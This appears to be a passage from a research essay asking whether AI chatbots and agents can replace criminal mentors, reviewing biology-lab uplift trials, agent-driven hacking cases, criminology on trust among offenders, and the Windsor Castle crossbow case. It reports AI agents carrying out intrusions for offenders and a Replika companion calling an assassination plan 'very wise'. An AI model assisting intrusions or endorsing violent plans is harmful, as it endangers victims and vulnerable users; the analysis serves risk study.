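Hacking happens on a computer, where a chatbot can read an error message or write a command. In a biology laboratory, a beginner also has to handle equipment and judge whether living cells look healthy. By early 2025, AI models were beating specialists on written biology tests. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026). But nobody knew whether a novice with such a model could do the laboratory work.

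*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial run in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025 by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots. Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and paid them by the hour to attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI as well as the internet and 76 to use only the internet. Everyone had four hours of training in using chatbots before learning which group they were in. The models had no safety classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous questions and answers.

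The organisers set five tasks that used harmless materials and together resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They stated the goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to choose what they needed from a stock list that included irrelevant items. People could try each task as often as they liked. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, and only four with AI and five without did so.

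| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 |
| Cell culture (core) | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

Some of the percentages here are calculated from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues report for every task. None of the differences was statistically significant across all 153 people. Cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing in a dish) came closest, with a p-value of 0.059. That figure comes from a one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit from AI, and a test that also looked for harm would roughly double it. The cell culture difference was larger among the 128 people who attended nearly every session (79.7%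 succeeded with AI and 62.5% without), and it was significant by the same one-sided test. People with AI also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average, and typically needed three attempts instead of four.

After seeing these results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one model. They estimated that AI made a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices would manage a task with the internet alone, the best guess is that 28% would manage it with AI, with a plausible range of 15% to 52%. Under the model, the probability that AI helps at all is about 85%, and a very large benefit is unlikely, though a doubling is possible.

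Counting only completed tasks also misses partial progress. The study divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group completed each step except the last one in assembling DNA. The researchers estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. As in RAND's trial, AI seems to have helped people start and get further, but it did not clearly help more of them finish.

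The similar completion rates for the core tasks are therefore poor evidence that AI was useless. Only nine people completed them, and a few more successes in either group would have changed the comparison. With success this rare, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed. Outside forecasters also expected too much, predicting 12% and 27%. They were 47 specialists in biosecurity or virology and 30 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction (Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

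### Bad advice or missing know-how?

Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. The AI group sent chatbots an average of 23 messages a day, but became less convinced of the chatbots' value between the second and eighth weeks. The internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration conveys some laboratory skills better than text, such as how to keep a sample sterile or recognise healthy cells. Collins's ranking predicts this, because such skills depend partly on the hands and eyes. A video can show a beginner the correct movement but cannot detect the beginner's mistakes. A chatbot sometimes could, because 60% of the AI group uploaded images. However, participants who uploaded more images or used the chatbots more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture.

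Much of the chatbots' advice was also wrong. When novices were assembling DNA, the models often recommended the wrong materials. People with AI first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but were no quicker to request the right ones. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 reanalysis of the participants' transcripts, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found that incorrect advice was frequent and concluded that missing tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. They also found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. A newer chatbot might therefore help more, although novices may still be unable to carry out its advice.

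Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that biosecurity specialists rely too much on attackers' lack of laboratory experience. The cell-culture results give that argument some support. People traditionally learn this work from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group learned it without a teacher or a chatbot. Hong and colleagues say that success was much more common than they had expected, although they had assumed a 53% success rate in their calculations before the trial, close to the 55% they observed.

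The laser builders Collins interviewed could not get by with written sources, but they had no videos. The novices also had advantages that a lone offender would lack, including an equipped laboratory, a supply of cells and paid time to practise. When they assembled DNA, they could send samples to a laboratory service and learn within a day what they had made, which gave them some of the correction a mentor would provide.

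### A pilot in which experts stepped in

Romero-Severson and colleagues earlier ran a much smaller laboratory study at Los Alamos. They asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to get bacteria to produce a particular protein, a common task that takes about three days. Five had the internet and ChatGPT o1, a 2024 model, while the other five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three people with ChatGPT and one without it completed all three days.

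If four of the ten participants were going to succeed whichever group they were in, a difference that large in ChatGPT's favour would happen by chance about a quarter of the time. A final test also showed that one of the three ChatGPT users counted as successful had not produced the protein. The results after a second attempt are even less reliable, because the paper describes one additional success in the internet group, which would bring that group's total to two, but gives the total as three.

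An expert offered help to participants in both groups when they were stuck, for example by suggesting how to word another question to the chatbot. The pilot is unusual among these studies because participants had something like an occasional teacher. Since both groups had this help, the study can't show how much it added or whether it mattered more with ChatGPT or without it. The internet group's results are also a poor guide to what people could have done alone.

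Before the main pilot, volunteers tried a version of ChatGPT with camera input and speech. In principle, the camera should help learners who don't know what to mention, but volunteers had trouble pointing it at their work, found the interface distracting and mostly went back to written instructions. They also repeatedly got instructions to press red buttons on equipment that had none. The camera did not make this model a competent instructor, though later systems may interpret images much better.

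### Why the effects were larger on a computer

AI made a much bigger difference in Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study by the AI company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio. "In silico" means done entirely on a computer. The 57 novices worked on eight sets of tasks, ranging from multiple-choice questions about viruses to programming problems that took hours. With AI, they could consult several models and compare the answers.

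Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI had an accuracy of just over 17%, compared with about 5% for novices with only the internet, so those with AI were right roughly three and a half times as often. The paper describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). On most of the tests that had expert scores for comparison, novices with AI did better than experts working without it.

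The effect was probably larger on written tests than in the laboratory mainly because a chatbot can answer a written question by itself. On one molecular biology test, AI models working alone scored 0.49 out of 1 and novices with AI scored 0.25, so the novices seem to have lowered the score. Those who deferred more to the AI tended to do better. In the laboratory, novices still had to carry out the advice by hand, and a mistake with living cells can ruin several days of work, while a wrong answer on a test affects only that question.

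Novices with AI did beat the models on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult academic questions (0.28, against 0.21 for the best model alone). Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that people add something on more open-ended problems. But the result is weak evidence for human skill, because some participants had found questions from the test posted in full online, which led the researchers to stop collecting data for it early.

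AI made no clear difference on a long virology task, where novices scored 0.53 with it and 0.58 without it. The researchers had given everyone the published paper on which the task was based, and they suspect this removed much of AI's benefit because people didn't have to search for the information. If so, AI helped on other tasks partly by finding the right information, which a teacher can also do by handing over the right document. The comparison also has problems, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models refused some requests.

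This study was also less tightly controlled than the RAND and Active Site trials. Ten participants alternated between having AI and not having it in a fixed order, and only the other 47 were randomly assigned. Zhang and colleagues emphasise that about 90% of those with AI had little difficulty with safeguards, which suggests that safeguards would hinder an attacker much less than RAND's results did. However, the figure counts people who gave no indication of difficulty in what they wrote, and some may have met refusals without mentioning them.

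### Alone by design

The Active Site trial kept its novices apart from anyone who might have taught them. Its organisers blocked email, messaging apps and chat rooms for both groups. Participants could read discussion forums but could not post, comment or vote, and they had agreed not to study the tasks outside the sessions. These restrictions suited Hong and colleagues' aim of imitating a beginner without outside help.

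But the trials also ruled out asking other people questions, which was how beginners on the Zeus forums had obtained detailed explanations. Only the chatbots could therefore respond to a particular person's problem. Even with that advantage, the chatbots made only a modest difference, and the gain might well have been smaller if the internet group could have asked strangers for help.

These beginners had no teacher, but the organisers chose the goal, supplied the materials and equipment, and paid people to keep coming back. An apprenticeship network may supply tools and a reason to continue, but both groups in this trial already had them, so the results apply to someone who mainly lacks instruction. Someone working alone would also have to obtain everything unaided and might give up after a week. The trial does not measure how much a chatbot would help with either problem.

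The RAND and Active Site trials had only two of the four groups needed, as in the surgical example, to tell whether AI substitutes for a teacher or complements one. They estimated what AI adds for someone without a teacher (*A* − *N*), but not what it adds for someone with one (*B* − *H*).

The laboratory results could fit AI being either a substitute for a teacher or a complement to one. In cell culture, *A* − *N* was about 14 percentage points. If a good teacher alone would have got 90% of the novices through, AI could have added at most 10 points for people with a teacher. That is less than 14, so AI would be a substitute. In assembling DNA, *A* − *N* was about −3 points, partly because the novices could not tell when the chatbot had recommended the wrong materials. A teacher who could spot those errors might have let them benefit from the chatbot's speed. If AI then raised their success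 rate at all, it would be a complement.

The trials are even less informative about whether beginners would stop looking for mentors, because the participants had no mentors to begin with. None of these studies tested whether people could repeat the work later without AI. Someone who kept cells alive for weeks presumably learned something, but someone who copied a correct answer about viruses may not have.

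The models are also old by late 2026. ChatGPT o1 dates from 2024, and the newest models named in the other studies came out in August 2025. The Active Site novices had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks or so. The findings therefore apply to chatbots of that period. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice, which suggests that a repeat of the laboratory trial could turn out differently. RAND has since found that an AI agent can solve its hacking exercises with little human guidance, which makes it less important whether the beginner learns anything.

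## Can AI agents make learning the skill unnecessary?

An offender who can hand a job to an AI agent may never have to learn how to do it. The argument that agents make criminal mentors redundant is short:

1. A beginner needs a teacher only to acquire a skill.
2. An agent can exercise that skill for the beginner.
3. So a beginner with an agent needs no teacher.

Many offenders get more than skill from a teacher, including partners, protection and a better reputation. The claim that beginners need only skill is a better fit for people who want to cause damage or show off, because they have nothing to sell. Whether an agent can exercise the skill depends on the crime and has changed quickly. The argument also depends on people who lack a skill being able to tell an agent what to do and notice when it has failed.

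### RAND's exercises, with an agent

Sperisen and colleagues reused the exercises from RAND's human trial, in which almost nobody had finished the harder ones, even with a chatbot and eight hours. This time they gave the exercises to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models, which were publicly available in April 2026. The agent solved each exercise in under an hour, and usage fees totaled less than $20. Its instructions were simple and contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and it needed only a little human oversight to get past frozen processes.

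Sperisen and colleagues conclude that people with no expertise can now solve these exercises if they can install Claude Code. That is plausible, but the researchers ran the agent themselves, and they knew that every exercise had a solution. They also replaced the 2025 models with newer ones at the same time as they replaced chatbots with an agent, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from delegation. In one case, a model started from the progress a different model had made against the same target, which saved time and money.

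An exercise is also much easier than a crime. Nobody monitored these practice systems for intruders or tried to throw one out. The agent did not have to choose a victim, hide anyone's identity, collect a payment or find a buyer for stolen data. Sperisen and colleagues point out that AI may be helping defenders too, and call for tests against active defenders. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes one such format, a contest in which agents attack other systems while defending their own.

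Newer models have completed longer attacks in simulations. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports tests of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, by Britain's AI Security Institute. The model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in six of ten attempts, and an attack on a simulated industrial control system in three of ten. No model had completed the industrial attack before. Both simulations started with the attacker already inside the network. The institute said its evidence did not show how models would perform against companies that were defending themselves.

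By the autumn of 2026, hackers were using agents to break into real organisations. IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026) reported that a Chinese-speaking hacker had used them to breach more than 100 company websites. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) describes attacks on at least five Korean lenders that exposed customers' personal information. The attacks used Artex, an AI tool that companies can run to test their own defences, and police did not know whether one person or a group was responsible. In November, TechSpot's *FBI says hackers are using an autonomous AI tool* (2026) reported that hackers were using Artex to break into networks in under three hours.

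Banks employ security staff, so agents can evidently get past some real defences. Their failure rate is harder to know because failed attempts rarely make the news.

### Offenders who seem to have lacked the skill

An agent's success does not show whether the person directing it was a beginner. The cases closest to pure delegation are those in which the offender apparently could not have done the work themselves.

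By January 2025, someone in Britain was advertising ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, on criminal forums. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), the seller relied on Claude to write the encryption and fix faults, and apparently could not have done either alone. The packages cost between $400 and $1,200. The seller still needed the forums to reach customers, and those customers would have had to carry out the attacks. Anthropic banned the account but reports no arrest. It also gives no number of sales or victims, so the seller may have built a working product but sold few or no copies.

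The same report describes North Koreans who used false identities to get remote programming jobs at Western companies and sent their earnings home. They seemed unable to write basic code or communicate professionally in English without Claude, which helped them with applications, interviews and then the daily work. North Korea had previously trained such workers for years at its universities, which Anthropic argues limited how many it could deploy. If so, AI replaced years of human teaching, though not the organisation behind the workers. Anthropic banned these accounts too.

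Both accounts rest on Anthropic's reading of what people asked Claude to do. Somebody who asks for help with every task may be unable to do the work or may just be saving effort, and we can't always tell which from the records alone.

In a simpler case, Ryuki Hayashi, an unemployed 25-year-old, used AI chatbots to help him create a ransomware-like program at his home in Kawasaki in March 2023. A Japanese court sentenced him to three years in prison, suspended for four (Dissent, 2024, *In legal first, Japan convicts man of abusing AI to generate ransomware*). Hayashi said the code took him less than six hours. "I thought I could do anything if I asked AI", he said, according to Protos' *Japanese man sentenced to 3 years after creating crypto ransomware with AI*. He had hoped to make money from ransomware, but the court convicted him of creating the program, which is only the first part of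 an extortion. He also had some criminal experience, having impersonated other people to buy SIM cards as part of illicit part-time work.

*A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, June 2026) describes a novice who breached 14 companies. Claude and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, did the hands-on work. This largely fits the argument for delegation, because the agents got in even though the novice's instructions were vague. But the novice also left "a few gaping holes in his work", which an experienced accomplice might have caught. Ahmed (2026) likewise remarks in *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts* that AI won't cover up all of a user's mistakes.

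### Offenders who already knew a good deal

Most of the other people in these cases were not beginners. The Japanese teenagers are the easiest to mistake for beginners because they were so young.

One was a 17-year-old from Osaka, whom police suspected of taking about 7.25 million membership records from the Kaikatsu Club chain of internet cafes in January 2025. He used ChatGPT to help write and modify his program. But he had started programming in primary school and won an award in a cybersecurity competition, according to Jiji Press' *Police Arrest 17-Yr-Old over Cyberattack on Net Cafe Operator* (2025). Somebody shared the program in a group chat. Jiji Press' *18-Year-Old Arrested over Cyberattack on Internet Cafe Operator* (2026) reports the arrest of another member of the alleged group, who had once come third in a cybersecurity competition and denied some of the allegations. A 19-year-old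 had compiled the records into a database, and police suspected that a boy still in primary school at the time had taken part. By July 2026 the Osaka boy's case was before a juvenile court, and police had found no misuse of the records.

A second boy cancelled 46,812 accounts on the Bandai Channel streaming service in November 2025. ChatGPT helped him write the program, but he had found the weakness himself and had been programming since about the age of ten, according to Jiji Press' *Japanese Boy Arrested for Booting Users off Streaming Service*. The Record reports that he admitted the allegations and told police he had no grudge against the company and enjoyed analysing network communications. He had no data to sell and apparently no accomplices, so he needed little besides skill, most of which he had taught himself before he used the chatbot.

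Three boys aged 14 to 16 wrote a program that used ChatGPT to sign up for Rakuten Mobile phone lines in other people's names. The Japan Times (2025) reports that the eldest led the programming and that the boys bought the logins from someone they had met on the messaging app Telegram. The Star's *Online clandestine crimes spreading among Japanese children* (2025) reports that they are suspected of reselling the lines for cryptocurrency worth 7.5 million yen. The boys admitted the allegations after their arrest. AI may have saved them some programming, but they still needed other people to sell them the stolen logins and to buy the phone lines.

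In October 2026, Seoul police announced a much larger case, accusing a 32-year-old man and six accomplices of stealing 8.2 million records from about 90 organisations over 13 months. The Korean news report *'모두의 AI 해킹' 시대 왔나…개인정보 820만건 탈취 일당 덜미* (박, 2026) treats the case as evidence that anyone can now hack with AI. According to *南韓首偵AI輔助駭客案 七人遭捕竊逾800萬筆個資* (何, 2026), the ringleader had studied arts and sport and had learned from YouTube videos and blogs. He had also spent three years carrying out mock attacks at a security company, and *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (The Korea Times, 2026) says he learned hacking skills there.

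Agents made him much faster. He broke into about 30 organisations in the first year, or one every 12 days. After he started using Artex with a coding agent at the end of August 2026, he broke into 60 in 44 days, or one every 18 hours. That is about 16 times as fast, although he also became less selective about his targets and may have spent more time on the work. The police said that an attack on this scale used to take a whole hacking group. On that account, the agents did work that other hackers would once have done. He had finished his own training four years earlier, so the agents did not replace it.

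The extra break-ins brought in almost no money. The ring demanded 360 million won (about $272,000) from 38 organisations, and one of them paid 300,000 won (about $230). Police caught the accomplices first, then identified the ringleader from records of the hacking and arrested him on 15 October.

Two cases from Anthropic also involve individuals doing the work of a team. The 2025 report describes an extortionist who used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations in a month, demanding between $75,000 and $500,000 from each victim. Claude carried out much of the intrusion, sorted the stolen data and suggested how much to demand. But the extortionist had given it written instructions on preferred methods and which targets to prioritise, which suggests experience. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a lone French-speaking activist who used Claude against 42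 political parties, media outlets and other organisations and got inside at least 14. The activist wanted to expose people rather than make money, and so needed no buyer. Anthropic presents the case as an example of AI turning low-level activists into serious attackers, but we can't tell from the campaign what this person could do before. Anthropic banned the extortionist's accounts and disrupted the activist's campaign, and names no accomplices in either case.

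### Running an agent or hiring a criminal

Offenders could hire skilled people long before they could use AI agents, so an agent is better compared to a person who sells criminal services than to a mentor.

Agents are cheap. The hacker who breached more than 100 websites reportedly spent about $50 on AI for each attack. In an experiment at Stanford University, an agent called ARTEMIS came second in a contest with professional security testers. It cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 for a professional, according to Euronews (2025). The British seller's ransomware cost $400, and a buyer would still have had to get it onto a victim's computer.

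A success costs more than an attempt, however, because some attempts fail. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, a success costs *c*/*p* on average, so a $50 attempt that works one time in five costs $250 per success. The odds depend partly on the instructions. SC Media describes tests in which agents solved nine security challenges when researchers directed them to the right place. Given a broad target and less direction, they could not solve all nine, and each success typically cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. The agents jumped from one possibility to another without investigating any of them properly. Knowing where to look is part of what an experienced burglar has learned, and it seems useful for directing an agent too.

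The user also has to recognise when an agent has failed. Success is obvious in a practice exercise, and a customer who pays someone to knock a website offline can check by trying to visit it. Other work is harder to judge. The Stanford researchers found that 82% of the flaws ARTEMIS submitted were valid, so a user who could not check them would have accepted the invalid ones too, about one in six. With ransomware, a buyer might discover a fault only when a victim's files failed to lock, or to unlock after payment.

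Hacking contests suggest that experienced people get more from agents. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (IT Brief New Zealand, 2026) reports that in Hack The Box's November 2025 competition, agents raised the output of elite teams by up to 4.1 times, compared with up to 1.4 times across all teams, and that less-skilled teams had weaker results. In a later contest, 17 of the top 25 teams used agents, but the best human team still beat the best AI team, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*. The teams chose whether to use agents, but if the pattern holds for offenders, an agent would complement experience, and a beginner could gain from a mentor who can interpret the agent's output. In contrast, RAND found that simple instructions were enough for well-defined tasks.

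An AI agent gains nothing by cheating its user, as a hired criminal might, but the company that runs it can close the account halfway through a crime. Offenders who look for a less watchful supplier can be cheated by that supplier. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a group that sold cheap access to Claude, secretly passed customers' requests to a different model, and stole the customers' login details. A beginner may be no better at judging an AI reseller than at judging a hacker for hire.

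### Crimes that leave the computer

Delegation works best for crimes that begin and end on a computer, such as cancelling strangers' streaming accounts. It could also work for fraud by text message, because an agent can write to the victim and read the replies. Even in computer crime, people usually still do some of the work. Anthropic found in its 2026 cases that humans were still heavily involved in choosing targets, turning the results into money and reviewing the agents' work.

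An AI agent could collect information about a neighbourhood for a burglar, but somebody still has to enter the house, notice if a neighbour is watching and carry the goods away. A pickpocket can delegate even less. An agent could not have kept the cells in the laboratory trial alive unless it controlled equipment that could do the work, and someone planning such work in secret would still need the materials.

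An offender can hire someone to do the physical part, as the London phishing group did. The offender then doesn't need to learn that part, but must find someone willing to do it and trust them with evidence of the crime.

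## Can a chatbot supply trust, contacts and encouragement?

An offender who hires someone to collect stolen money cannot go to court if that person keeps it. The person may also be an informer or a police officer. In *Codes of the underworld*, the sociologist Diego Gambetta studied how criminals deal with one another under these conditions. They can't advertise openly, and no official body will settle their disputes or certify the quality of their work.

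### Proof that an impostor could not afford

Talking like a criminal proves little, because anyone can put on dark glasses and say he is ready to do business. *Criminal ISO other criminals*, a post on kottke.org, reprints a passage in which Gambetta quotes Joseph Pistone, an FBI agent who infiltrated two New York mafia families. Pistone wrote that on the street "everybody is suspicious of everybody else until you prove yourself".

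Better proof takes the form of a costly signal, an action that a genuine offender can afford and an impostor can't. Suppose that acceptance as a partner is worth *B*, and that giving the proof costs a real offender *r* and an impostor *i*. The proof separates them if

*r* < *B* < *i*

because only real offenders then find it worth giving. Committing a serious crime can meet this condition, since police forces rarely let undercover officers do it. Pistone got in anyway, so criminals' checks sometimes fail.

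Chatbots make it easier to fake any proof that consists of words, such as the tutorials that closed forums asked applicants to write. Established offenders may respond by demanding another kind of proof or by refusing to deal with strangers. AI could therefore help beginners become more skilled while making it harder for them to find partners online.

Committing violent crimes with accomplices may be one of the harder ways for recruits to prove their commitment to a criminal group. Meneghini, Campedelli and colleagues (2021), in *Criminal Careers Prior to Recruitment into Italian Organized Crime*, examined the records of 9,994 people convicted of mafia offences in Italy. People who committed their first mafia offence at 26 or younger had more often committed violent crimes with others beforehand than those who were older. This fits the idea that recruits use violence to show commitment, although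 Meneghini and colleagues say it may also be part of their training. The research they review suggests criminal groups take on some older recruits for their expertise in fields such as finance, law and transport. If AI makes that expertise easy to get, newcomers will have less to offer in return for admission.

Offenders can also trust each other because each could ruin the other. Washington Monthly's *how violence is a source of trust* (2013) introduces research on this by Paolo Campana and Federico Varese. Two people who each know that the other has committed a violent act both have something to reveal if they fall out. The article compares this to the economist Thomas Schelling's point that the right to be sued is valuable in business, because a firm that nobody could sue would struggle to get anyone to sign a contract with it. Criminals can also enforce agreements by violence, but Campana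 points out in a magazine of the RCMP, Canada's federal police, that violence often works against them because it attracts attention and makes associates nervous.

A user who tells a chatbot about his crimes gives the company behind it information that could convict him, and gets nothing to hold over the company in return. The conversation would not reassure a potential partner either, because a chatbot has nothing to lose if its recommendation is wrong. When an older swindler vouches for her apprentice, her buyers believe her partly because she would lose their business if he turned out to be an informer.

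### Finding suitable accomplices

Tremblay (1993), in *Searching for Suitable Co-Offenders*, argued that most earlier research had overlooked how hard it is to find accomplices. In his account, whether someone commits a crime depends partly on whether he can find suitable accomplices, and the compromises he makes in choosing them affect how long his criminal career lasts and which crimes it includes. *The Role of Neighborhood Context in Youth Co‐Offending* builds on this argument, proposing that whatever makes neighbours generally trust each other also helps young offenders find accomplices they can trust.

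If Tremblay is right, AI could change who commits crime even if it doesn't introduce anyone to an accomplice. A fraudster who uses AI in place of a programmer and a translator needs to find two fewer people. A beginner who can't find accomplices may switch to a crime they can commit alone.

Offenders who meet online often don't know each other's names, which makes trust even harder. Lusthaus (2024), in *Reconsidering Crime and Technology*, a review of cybercrime research, asks how they built an industry that depends on cooperation. One answer is that they made rules. CarderPlanet, a forum for credit card fraudsters that opened in 2001, reviewed sellers' goods before letting the sellers trade. It also punished people who broke the rules and offered escrow, in which a third party holds the buyer's money until the seller delivers. Many later forums copied these arrangements, with mixed results.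 On Darkode, an elite forum that operated from 2007 to 2015, scammers and incompetent hackers still got in, and many disputes were never settled.

Software already does some of this work, such as collecting buyers' ratings. An AI system might inspect goods or decide disputes faster than a forum's officers can, but members would still have to entrust their money to whoever ran the system.

Many cybercriminals avoid having to trust strangers by working with people they have met. Lusthaus did field research in 20 countries and regularly found offenders cooperating offline. He told the University of Oxford he was most surprised by how many knew each other in person, though some had first met online. In Romania, he and Varese heard about a scam that involved an entire small community and had spread from neighbour to neighbour "like a disease", according to another University of Oxford article.

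### From stolen passwords to spendable money

The need for other people depends on the stage of the crime. For theft from online bank accounts, Lusthaus describes a business with three parts: making the malicious software, infecting victims' computers and dealing with the proceeds. The roles in this table come from his review, but the judgements about AI do not:

| Stage | Who usually does it | Could AI stand in? |
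|---|---|---|
| Planning the scheme and choosing targets | Organiser | Partly, because good results still depend on someone's judgement |
| Writing software and messages | Programmers, translators | Largely |
| Getting into computers and accounts | Infection specialists, people who trick victims | Increasingly |
| Getting past the bank's checks | Forgers, con artists who speak to the bank | Partly |
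| Receiving the stolen money | Money mules, who pass it through their accounts | No, though it could write the messages that recruit them |
| Collecting the money from the mules | Herders, who supervise the mules, and their leader | Only the record-keeping and instructions |

AI helps most at the start, where the work is writing and programming, and least where the money has to pass through an account in a real person's name. A mule who owns such an account can empty it and disappear, so organisers have good reason to recruit friends and neighbours, as they did in Romania.

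The later stages limit how much AI can add to the group's income. Suppose its members can steal $80,000 a week but the mules can move only $50,000. Doubling the thefts would not raise the group's income, though it would give the organiser a reason to look for more mules.

Other crimes need fewer people. An extortionist who demands cryptocurrency doesn't need a mule's bank account, although he still has to exchange the cryptocurrency for something he can spend. Someone who only wants to cause damage can skip the last two stages. But Lusthaus and his co-authors have argued that purely technical for-profit crimes may hardly exist, because breaking into a computer doesn't make money by itself.

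The researcher Bekkers says in the Cyber Security Coalition's *unmasking the offender* that groups commit almost all online frauds. But researchers may undercount lone fraudsters, who have no partner to give them away.

### What a mentor costs

A beginner who joins experienced offenders gets their contacts but also risks being robbed, betrayed or used by them. Each crime he commits with a mentor gives the mentor something to reveal about him. In principle the beginner could expose the mentor too, but his threat is weaker if the mentor has more money and friends.

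The Com, a loose collection of mostly English-speaking online networks, offers some extreme examples. Many of its members are minors, and their crimes range from hacking to violence and the sexual extortion of children. The FBI warned in July 2025 that members may try to steal cryptocurrency from other members who boast about how much they have. Physical extortion for cryptocurrency can involve kidnapping and torture. According to another FBI warning, leaders of some groups punish disobedient members by "swatting" them or their families, which means making a hoax emergency call that sends police to someone's home. The FBI also says that members recruit American juveniles to commit crimes because they mistakenly believe the justice system can't pursue minors.

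A chatbot will not rob its user or threaten his family, and it takes no share of the proceeds. Let *M* be what a beginner and a mentor take together, *s* the mentor's share, and *q* the chance that the mentor keeps everything. If the beginner could take *C* alone with a chatbot, he makes more money with the mentor only if

(1 − *q*)(1 − *s*)*M* > *C*

If the mentor takes half and there is a one-in-five chance that he keeps it all, *M* has to be more than 2.5 times *C* for the beginner to gain, so a mentor who only doubled the takings would leave him worse off. But if the beginner can't finish the crime alone, *C* is zero, and even a mentor who takes most of the money is worth having. The formula leaves out the risk of arrest, which could make a mentor more or less attractive. The Quebec prisoners who had mentors were punished less than the others, but a mentor can also inform on the beginner.

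Many would-be offenders can't choose between a mentor and a chatbot. Most of the Quebec prisoners named no mentor, and some people know nobody who could help them offend. Without a chatbot, these people would have to use a search engine or give up. Even mediocre advice, available at any hour, could matter more to them than to an apprentice, especially for crimes that need no partner or buyer.

Using a chatbot may be less private than it seems. A mentor who informs on an offender has to rely largely on memory and may expose his own crimes. The company that runs a chatbot may have a dated record of everything the user typed, and would not incriminate itself by sharing it. It can also ban the user, as Anthropic did with the British ransomware seller. An offender who runs a model on his own computer avoids the company, but police who seize the computer may still find the conversations.

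### A companion that approved of the plan

Contacts and protection don't explain why a beginner keeps going after a failure or thinks the crime is acceptable. Social learning theory, which the criminologist Ronald Akers developed from Sutherland's ideas, is meant to explain both. According to the theory, people imitate those around them, adopt their justifications, and repeat behaviour that brings approval or other rewards.

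A chatbot can produce justifications for crime and approval of it, unless its safeguards prevent this. It can also offer frequent contact, one of the things Sutherland thought gave companions influence, since a lonely user may talk to it more than to anyone else. But it has no criminal career to admire or imitate, and its approval may mean little to a user who knows that it responds to nearly everything with approval.

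Jaswant Singh Chail took a chatbot's approval seriously. On Christmas Day 2021, when he was 19, police arrested him in the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. He told them he was there to kill Queen Elizabeth II. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023) describes his conversations that month with "Sarai", an artificial companion he had created on the Replika app.

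Chail already had the idea when he joined Replika on 2 December 2021. Hilliard found that he had thought of killing the Queen earlier that year. He had also looked for a gun on the dark web, and he bought the crossbow online on 9 November. The chatbot gave him someone to confide in, or something he treated as someone. He wrote in his journal that he had been lying to pretty much everyone except Sarai.

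On 5 December he told the chatbot that he was an assassin and asked whether it still loved him. On 17 December he wrote that he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen. The chatbot replied "that's very wise", according to the prosecution's account in The Journal, an Irish news site. Five days later he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and the chatbot reassured him this would be all right.

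Two psychiatrists thought such replies may have affected Chail. One, instructed by the prosecution, said the chatbot's supportive programming may have strengthened his intentions. The other, who was treating him, thought he had been particularly vulnerable to encouragement because he was lonely, depressed and suicidal.

But the chatbot may also have helped to stop him. On 11 December, when Chail said he would probably die, it replied that his purpose was to live. He later told police that he had remembered this in the castle grounds and realised that he was not a killer. Hilliard accepted that this was why Chail abandoned the plan. The chatbot seems to have responded supportively to whatever Chail had just said, approving of the killing in one conversation and objecting to his death in another. A human accomplice who wanted the attack to succeed would have had reason to be more consistent.

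Nobody can know what Chail would have done without the app. His case is also weak evidence about ordinary offenders. Hilliard found that he was psychotic by the day of the attack and believed he would be reunited with Sarai after death. He wanted no money and had no accomplices, so he did not need the chatbot to supply a buyer or a partner. Even so, he doubted its affection and asked whether it loved him only because of its programming. It answered that it was "a robot through and through", but a day later it told him their love was real.

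Chail's conversations with Replika became evidence against him, and he was sentenced to nine years in custody, which he began in a secure hospital. Replika in 2021 was much simpler than the chatbots of late 2026. Newer ones may be more persuasive, but they may also be better at detecting a dangerous plan and refusing to endorse it, and we can't tell from Chail's case which of these matters more.

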